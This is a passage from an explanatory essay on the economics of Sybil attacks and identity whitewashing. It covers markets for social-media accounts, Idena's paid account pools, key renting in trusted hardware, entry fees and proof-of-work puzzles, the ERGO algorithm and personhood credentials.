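| Instagram | $0.10 | $298 | 26,998 |
| TikTok | $0.11 | $755 | 20,807 |

These are asking prices, and nobody knows how many accounts sold or for how much. Buyers are paying for an audience as well as a clean record, so the figures probably overstate the price of a clean record alone. Sellers' descriptions may also be unreliable. The 1,700 TikTok accounts that Beluri and colleagues could look up had a median of one follower. The figures still suggest that a startup cost much above $17 on a platform like X would do little to deter someone willing to break the rule against buying accounts.

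Beluri and colleagues could look up 11,457 of the accounts, and classified about a third as having posted scams. That share is rough, because they labelled whole groups of similar posts after reading a sample, and counted requests for likes and follows as scams. Very little of the trade they found was hidden, since six underground markets had only 65 relevant posts. The trade is also not new, as Maleki and colleagues cite earlier research by Thomas and co-authors on an underground market for Twitter accounts. Beluri and colleagues credit Thomas with finding patterns in names and registrations that reveal accounts created in bulk.

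### How organisers took over Idena's accounts

Idena, a cryptocurrency network launched in August 2019, tried to make accounts hard to sell. It aimed to give each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards, and used regular tests to check that a human was behind each account. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, follows the network up to May 2022. Nikulin is one of Idena's founders, and Nikulin and Berman both hold its currency, but the paper's findings are unflattering to the project.

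Every one to three weeks, all participants took a test at the same time. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles, each with a series of pictures that formed a story in one order and made no sense in another. Bots failed these tests throughout the study period. Because everyone took the test at once, one person could rarely maintain two accounts, and very rarely three. An account reached full status after four tests, and its holder then had to keep passing them.

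Idena also locked 20% of each account's earnings in the account as a stake. Anyone with the key could withdraw the stake, but doing so destroyed the account's status. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the buyer's money, withdraw the stake and leave the buyer with nothing. A buyer would also have had to pass every later test. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, these measures discouraged the sale of accounts.

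Organisers responded by paying people instead of buying their accounts. In many cases the organiser held the key from the start, sometimes by giving participants modified software that hid it, and the participants only had to turn up for the tests. The stake did not prevent this because participants could not withdraw it without the key, and the tests did not prevent it because the same person could take them every time. The first sign was many accounts sending their rewards to the same address at the same moment. In December 2020, a Russian organiser told Idena's team about a pool of more than 500 paid people.

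An account typically earned $2 to $14 for about 30 minutes' work every one to three weeks. Nobody outside the pools knows how much of this the participants received. At the median wages that Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, half an hour's work was worth about $0.36 in Indonesia and $1.09 in Russia. An organiser who paid these rates could have kept $0.91 to $13.64 each time, before other costs. Taking a new account through all four tests would have cost $1.44 in Indonesian wages, and the account could start earning after the first test.

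In March 2021, Idena began letting accounts join pools openly, without giving the organiser their keys. This made many pools visible but also cheaper to run, because one computer could now serve a whole pool. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61%, while accounts outside pools fell from 62% to 27%.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In each pool, accounts acted simultaneously or one after another, and money flowed to the organiser, which suggested that organisers still held the accounts' keys. Counting pools linked by transfers as one left 23 separate organisations. In May 2022, these made up less than 0.6% of the independent parties in the network but controlled at least 40% of its accounts and about 48% of its rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of accounts and 24%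 of rewards.

It is less certain how many participants understood the arrangement. Some may have handed over their keys willingly to avoid running a computer all day. Ohlhaver and colleagues think most didn't know what they were giving up, partly because the researchers found no advertisements for key-keeping services and no complaints from participants about broken promises. Two organisers with about 14% of all accounts also confirmed that they paid people to take the tests. Either way, the network treated hundreds of accounts under one controller as independent.

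Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that paying people to prove they weren't bots gave better-informed people a reason to use them like bots. In their view, once a system makes accounts hard to sell, people start hiring participants instead. World ID, which identifies people by scanning their irises, may still be at the stage where accounts are sold, since they cite an allegation that its accounts once sold for $30. Idena limited the damage in one respect by counting votes per computer rather than per account, so the pools that held 61% of accounts had only 2.4% of the votes.

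### Renting a key without trusting the other side

In an ordinary rental, the owner gives the renter a copy of the key, and either can cheat the other. Puddu, Lain and colleagues (2019) showed in *TEEvil* that a trusted execution environment can solve this problem for what they call "identity lease". A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change.

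*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) describes a cryptocurrency wallet built on the same idea. The wallet creates the key inside the protected hardware, so no person sees it. Whenever somebody asks for a signature, the wallet checks who is asking, what the message is and whether the current rules allow it. For instance, an owner can rent out the right to vote on one proposal, and the wallet then blocks the owner from voting on it too. The public record doesn't show that two people are using the identity. Creating a set of rules cost about five cents at October 2024 prices.

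Renting is less of a threat to a startup cost when the renter plans something that could get the identity banned, because the owner would bear the loss. In the storage network, an owner who means to stay expects to lose 0.95 × 0.5 × 45.2 = 21.5 by lending the identity for one act of cheating. The renter gains only 20, so they can't agree on a price. They could if the owner was leaving anyway, didn't understand the risk, or could buy a cheap replacement. An owner can accept almost any rent for uses that don't risk a ban, such as voting or getting past an entry check.

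This kind of rental also depends on hardware that has leaked secrets before. Austgen and colleagues set that problem aside in their analysis. In Idena, Ohlhaver and colleagues found that people who wanted control of accounts preferred to pay for participants' time, perhaps because it was easier.

### Which defences work after the owner hands over the key?

A non-transferable credential, often called a soulbound token, is a digital certificate that can't move from one address to another. Its owner can still hand over the key to the address, though. Austgen and colleagues demonstrated this with Flashbots, which had issued such tokens to its employees. Flashbots sent one to an address whose key existed only inside protected hardware. The researchers could then have sold access to that address, but they gave the key to a real employee instead.

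One proposed countermeasure to renting is a proof of "complete knowledge", which shows that some user has had unrestricted access to the key. A renter can then never be sure that the protected hardware holds the only copy, and the owner might use another copy to interfere. But the proof doesn't show that the right person has the key, so an organiser who held 500 participants' keys outright could provide it for every account.

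A system can also cancel an identity's standing when it changes hands, but only if it learns of the transfer. Reporting a sale would destroy the standing being sold, so owners have a reason to pass on the key secretly. The rule therefore mainly prevents open sales, including those that might have given a retiring owner a reason to stay honest. Idena's stake didn't depend on detecting transfers because it worked by making buyers afraid of sellers, but it failed when organisers held the keys from the start and so had no seller to fear.

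A refundable deposit still deters misconduct after an identity changes hands, because whoever controls the identity can lose the deposit. It also sets a minimum price, since an operator who can leave and withdraw a deposit of 40 won't sell the identity for less. An operator who earned an identity through five periods of unpaid work can't recover that work by leaving, so an identity that cost 45.2 to earn may sell for much less.

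Another approach is to make existing members answer for newcomers. In MagMell, a network that Prost has designed but not built, members stake some of their own reputation when they vouch for someone, and the network destroys any reputation they lose. The voucher bears this penalty no matter who holds the newcomer's key. Suppose the storage network required only four unpaid periods, which would make K 37.1, about 5 too low to deter cheating. If a voucher lost 6 each time a newcomer they vouched for was banned, they would want at least 5.4 to vouch for someone they knew would cheat until caught. That would raise the cost of a new identity to 42.5, just enough to deter cheating.

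The penalty can't exceed what the voucher's own identity is worth to them, so it has little effect on someone who is about to leave or who bought an identity cheaply in order to vouch. Mistaken bans also make it risky to vouch for honest people. If the network wrongly bans 2% of honest identities each period, someone who vouches for an honest newcomer and remains liable for 20 periods has a 33% chance of losing their stake. Ending the liability after five periods would cut that to 10%, but the newcomer could then sell the key in the sixth period.

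## Who bears the cost, and can it be shifted to attackers?

A fee deters people only as much as they would miss the money. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with a market where rich players value money one-hundredth as much as poor players. Everyone plays the usual prisoner's dilemma, a tenth of the players leave after each period, and each new name costs a fee F. Paying the fee hurts a poor player as much as losing F units of payoff, and a rich player as much as losing F/100 units.

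As with dues, a fee for new names deters cheating only if it lowers a player's payoff by at least 1.11. That requires a fee of at least 1.11 for poor players and 111 for rich ones. But honest participation is worth only 10 (1 per period for an average of ten periods), so poor players won't pay more than 10, and any fee high enough to deter the rich excludes the poor. At a fee of 10, a rich player gains 1 by cheating and loses only 0.1 in payoff by buying a new name.

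If few players are rich, it may be better to put up with their cheating. Suppose the fee is 1.11, everyone trusts newcomers, and 10% of players are rich and cheat in every period. Poor players then get 0.8 per period instead of 1, and joining is still well worth the fee. Once more than about 44% of players are rich, poor players can't recover even this small fee, so they leave.

Shops handle this kind of problem by charging customers different prices, but a permissionless system has no information about who is rich. Dues avoid the problem in this example because newcomers pay them by being cheated by veterans, which hurts rich and poor players equally.

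### Giving the fees back

The system could divide the entry fees equally among the players. In a system of 1,000 players where 100 newcomers arrive each period and pay 111 each, every player gets back 11.1 per period, so someone who stays for ten periods recovers the whole fee. Cheats who rejoin under new identities still lose, because almost all of each extra fee goes to other players.

Friedman and Resnick see two problems with this. First, the refund is 11 times what a player earns from the game, so people would keep their names active after losing interest. Second, people who expect to leave soon don't get their money back. Someone who stays for three periods pays 111, receives 33 in refunds and 3 from the game, and ends up 75 worse off. Newcomers also need the 111 on the day they join, which excludes poor players. If the fees go to charity instead, nobody has a reason to stay on for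 the refunds, but poor players are still excluded.

Unpaid work also penalizes operators who stay only briefly. In the storage network from the earlier examples, five unpaid periods cost an operator 30 in work, and each later period brings a profit of 4. Even ignoring discounting, an operator has to stay for 13 periods to come out ahead. An honest operator who can spare a disk for only ten periods would lose by joining.

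Honest people whom the network bans by mistake have to pay the startup cost again. Such mistakes narrow the range of workable startup costs, and they fall very unevenly. If the network wrongly bans 2% of honest operators each period and they all return, then after 50 periods 36% have paid only once, while 26% have paid at least three times. The real distribution is probably more uneven, since an operator with an unreliable power supply will keep failing audits. Letting people back in free whenever they say they made a mistake wouldn't work because, as Friedman and Resnick point out, others would then cheat and say the same.

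### One price for spammers and everyone else

Email provides a historical test of whether a single requirement for all users can stop abusers without burdening honest users. In 1992, Dwork and Naor proposed requiring senders to solve a computational puzzle for each message. Most people would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer would run out of computing time. The puzzle applies to each message rather than each new identity, but the designer still has to decide how difficult to make it.

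Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated in two ways how long a puzzle must take to limit spam. They first assumed that spammers buy their own machines, which cost about $1 a day each to run, and want another $1 a day per machine for their labour. At 0.1 cents per message, which spammers had charged in the past, a machine must send 2,000 messages a day to bring in $2. A 43-second puzzle would keep it from sending more. They then assumed that spammers hijack a million machines belonging to other people. To keep spam down to 1% of legitimate email, each machine must be limited to 250 messages a day, which requires a 346-second puzzle.

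The average honest machine sent about 60 messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so either limit seems to leave some room. But some people send far more than the average. Laurie and Clayton checked the limits against records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider:

| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time to solve each puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
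| Messages per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Limit as a multiple of honest average | 8 | 4 |
| Honest customers affected, judged by the day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest customers affected, judged by the hour | 5% | 13% |

The multiple of 8 allows for spammers buying machines four times as fast as ordinary users' machines. The hourly figures matter because many people switched on their computers shortly before sending email, while a spammer's machines could solve puzzles all day. Laurie and Clayton argued that a universal puzzle would need a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest people and spammers could do. Clayton later wrote in the mailing-list thread *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* that "the bad guys have more computers than the good guys".

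Adam Back, who invented the email puzzle hashcash, objected that a system could require a puzzle only for first contact between strangers. Laurie (2004) replied in the mailing-list post *Proof-of-work analysis* that the paper had tested puzzles on their own, and that such variations might change the result but would add many complications.

In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), Liu worked out a scheme that gives hard puzzles to new senders and those recently caught sending spam, and easy ones to senders with a good record. Distrusting newcomers made sense because, according to an industry estimate Liu reports, over 95% of email from previously unseen internet addresses was malicious. In a simulation where a filter judged 99% of messages correctly, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message and honest senders 52. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*,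 Gardner-Stephen similarly proposed giving puzzles only to senders of suspected spam.

Liu's reply shows that the puzzles don't have to be equally hard for everyone, but this solves less of the problem than it seems to. If each puzzle takes 52 seconds, an honest sender can send only 69 messages an hour, and at least 5% of the customers in Laurie and Clayton's records sometimes sent more. Liu also considers letting known senders skip the puzzles. But if the filter wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, someone who sends 100 has a 63% chance of having at least one flagged and then facing hard puzzles for a while. A hijacked machine also starts with its owner's good record, so the scheme depends on the filter catching it within minutes. A filter that catches 99% of spam could delete that spam whether or not senders had to solve puzzles.

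### Raising the price during an attack

A system can also keep the price low in quiet times and raise it when identities start arriving unusually fast. Gupta, Saia and Young, in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, describe an algorithm called ERGO that does this. A server runs it, or a randomly chosen committee of members if there is no server:

1. The server gives everyone who wants to join at the start a puzzle that costs one unit of work, and admits those who solve it.
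2. From then on, each newcomer gets a puzzle that costs one unit plus another for every identity that has joined recently. "Recently" means within the average time between two honest arrivals, which the server has to estimate.
3. When arrivals and departures since the last check exceed one eleventh of the membership, the server gives every member a one-unit puzzle and removes anyone who doesn't solve it immediately. It then starts counting again.

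The checks in step 3 keep false identities in the minority. An attacker with at most one eighteenth of the computing power can keep only about that share of the identities through a check, and the next check comes before arrivals and departures can raise the share to one sixth.

The server can estimate the rate of honest arrivals without knowing which members are honest. It waits until arrivals and departures have changed the membership by 5/12 since the last estimate, then divides the current number of members by the time this took. If the total stays constant, half of that change is arrivals, so 5/24 of the members are new. At most 4/24 of the members can be false, so at least 1/24 must be honest newcomers. The attacker therefore can't fake all of the turnover, and the estimate stays within a fixed factor of the true rate.

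The rising price is what makes attacks expensive. If *x* false identities join in the time it takes for one honest person to arrive, the attacker pays 1 + 2 + … + *x*, or about *x*²/2, while the honest person pays at most *x* + 1. Suppose a network has 6,000 honest members, one honest person joins and one leaves each minute, and the server's estimate is exact. The costs per minute, in units of work, are roughly:

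| False identities joining | Attacker pays for joining | Honest newcomer pays | All honest members pay for checks | Honest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 23 |
| 10 | 55 | 11 | 132 | 143 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 101 | 1,122 | 1,223 |
| 200 | 20,100 | 201 | 2,222 | 2,423 |

From the third row to the fourth, the attacker's spending quadruples but honest spending only doubles. Gupta and colleagues prove that, in general, if the attacker spends T per unit of time and honest people join at rate J, honest spending grows in proportion to √(TJ) + J. They also prove that no algorithm that bases its entry price on joining rates and regularly checks all members can do fundamentally better. Gupta, Saia and Young had earlier achieved the same bound in *Peace Through Superior Puzzling*, but only if honest people didn't arrive in bursts and their joining rate changed slowly.

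The formula leaves out a constant, about 17 in the example. Honest members therefore spend more than the attacker when ten false identities join each minute, and much less when 200 do. In simulations based on Bitcoin, Ethereum and two file-sharing networks, honest participants spent up to 100 times less with ERGO than with earlier defences during the largest attacks.

This work is also divided unevenly. When 200 false identities arrive each minute, an existing member does one unit of work about every three minutes, while an honest newcomer must do 201 units at once. Someone who only wants to keep newcomers out could deliberately raise the amount of work required to join.

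The guarantee needs at least 6,000 honest identities at all times and assumes that all honest participants have equal computing power. It also limits the attacker to one eighteenth of the total computing power, which is harder to satisfy. In a network of 6,000 ordinary processor cores, that limit is about a tenth of what one high-end graphics card can do on common hash puzzles. ERGO therefore needs a puzzle that gives special hardware little advantage. Honest members also have to keep solving puzzles during an attack, and Gupta and colleagues leave open how to reward them for it.

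Keeping false identities below one sixth of the members is enough for a group to reach agreement by standard methods that tolerate some dishonesty, but it does almost nothing to deter a patient offender. A storage operator who gets banned once a month can wait for a minute when few others are joining and return for one or two units of work, the same small amount required of honest newcomers. One extra arrival a month doesn't increase the work required.

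### An identifier that nobody can replace

If nobody could get a second identity, newcomers wouldn't have to pay for the first. Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that gives each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each arena, such as a game site or a group of support forums. People can still use ordinary names, but others will cheat them if they do. Holders of the special identifiers can trust each other from the first meeting, because a bad record stays with its owner. The scheme produces nearly full cooperation, regardless of differences in wealth.

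In the storage network, a newcomer with such an identifier could start on full pay. Joining would be worth 80, compared with 34.8 when the first five periods are unpaid, and a permanent ban would take away all 80.

The intermediary doesn't need to know which identifier belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick suggest a blind signature, which works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The applicant creates a new pair of keys, disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, and sends it in a request signed with their real identity. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the disguised key. The applicant then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a key the intermediary has never seen. Applicants should wait before using the key, or the intermediary could guess that the newest identifier belongs to the latest applicant.

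Someone has to decide how much each arena covers. One identifier for all online auctions would make a bad record harder to escape, but a seller of sex toys may not want to sell children's toys under the same name. Each arena also needs a single issuer, or several that share their lists, because otherwise a person could get an identifier from each issuer. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the role of issuer and auditing the winner. A dishonest issuer could still give identifiers to invented people or refuse them to real ones.

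Ford's pseudonym parties do not rely on identity documents. Attendees gather in an enclosed area before a deadline, and the organisers then close the entrances. People leave one at a time, and an organiser scans one code from each. The organisers publish the list of codes, and anyone who watched or filmed the event can check its length against the number of people. Events in different places close their doors at the same moment, so nobody can attend two. To catch organisers who invent attendees, Ford suggests secretly sending people from other events to watch.

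The tokens last only until the next event, which gives everyone a second chance but weakens bans. A ban can last almost the whole time between events, but an operator banned just before an event loses very little. Cheaters would therefore do best to act shortly before each event, unless the network could link their new token to their old one.

### Personhood credentials in 2025 and 2026

Interest in these identifiers has grown as people have become harder to tell from programs online. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes how ideas first developed to protect cryptocurrency networks from Sybil attacks led to proposals for a general credential. A user gives an issuer evidence of who they are, and can later prove they hold a credential without revealing their identity.

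*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) argues that governments already do the hardest part. European Union countries must offer residents a free digital wallet containing identification data that is unique within the country. Under the proposal, a person shows this data once to a registered issuer and receives a limited number of blind-signed tokens. Their browser spends a token at each site, revealing only that some person vouches for the visitor. This would limit how many different visitors one person could appear to be at a site in a given period, but the limit depends on a wallet feature that doesn't yet exist.

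The proposal would limit Sybil attacks but not whitewashing. The tokens don't give visitors a lasting identifier, so a site can't recognise someone it has banned. Porcelli notes that a separate pseudonym for each site and period would allow bans, but the cryptographic tools for this version aren't ready to deploy. Even with those tools, a ban would last only until the period ended.

World ID, the iris-scanning system, has by its own count verified about 18 million people. Porcelli objects that it bases identity on a body measurement and leaves enrolment to one private operator. *BioBind* (2026) describes two ways for World ID to check later that the user is still the person who enrolled. One compares faces on the user's phone. The other, still a draft in October 2026, compares them on a protected cloud server that sees the raw images. Such checks make a credential harder to sell, but an organiser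 can still pay its owner to take part, as Idena's pools did.

Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to let others use their real identity. That seems right for a key that also opens a bank account, but less so for a credential whose owner has no other use for it. To counter bribery, Ford proposes a private booth that prints one real token and several fakes. Only the attendee knows which is real, so they can sell a fake and vote with the real one. This protects a secret vote, but not an identity that earns money, because the buyer would soon notice that a fake token earned nothing.

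All of these systems leave some people out. Not everyone has government papers, and Porcelli's proposal works only for people with a European wallet. Pseudonym parties don't require papers, but prisoners and people who have to work at that hour can't attend. Ford suggests varying the times and letting some absentees prove where they were by having their location tracked during the event.

### Second chances

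The most serious objection to an irreplaceable identifier is that a mistaken ban could last for life. If bans were permanent and the storage network wrongly banned 2% of honest operators each period, it would exclude about a third of them within 20 periods. But bans don't have to be permanent if operators can't escape them by taking a new identity. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a single period of punishment is enough to deter cheating when names are fixed.

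The storage network could suspend offenders instead. If it wrongly punishes 2% of honest operators each period and catches half of cheats, a suspension of 23 periods is just enough to deter a gain of 20 from cheating. An honest newcomer could then expect to earn 63 in total, allowing for mistaken suspensions. A startup cost that deterred the same gain would leave them with at most 19, because they would pay about 44 before earning anything.

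People without a credential could still join by paying the startup cost. Suspended operators could do the same, so the cost would have to stay at about 44 to deter cheating. But an honest newcomer with a credential would pay nothing, and an operator suspended by mistake could choose between waiting and paying.
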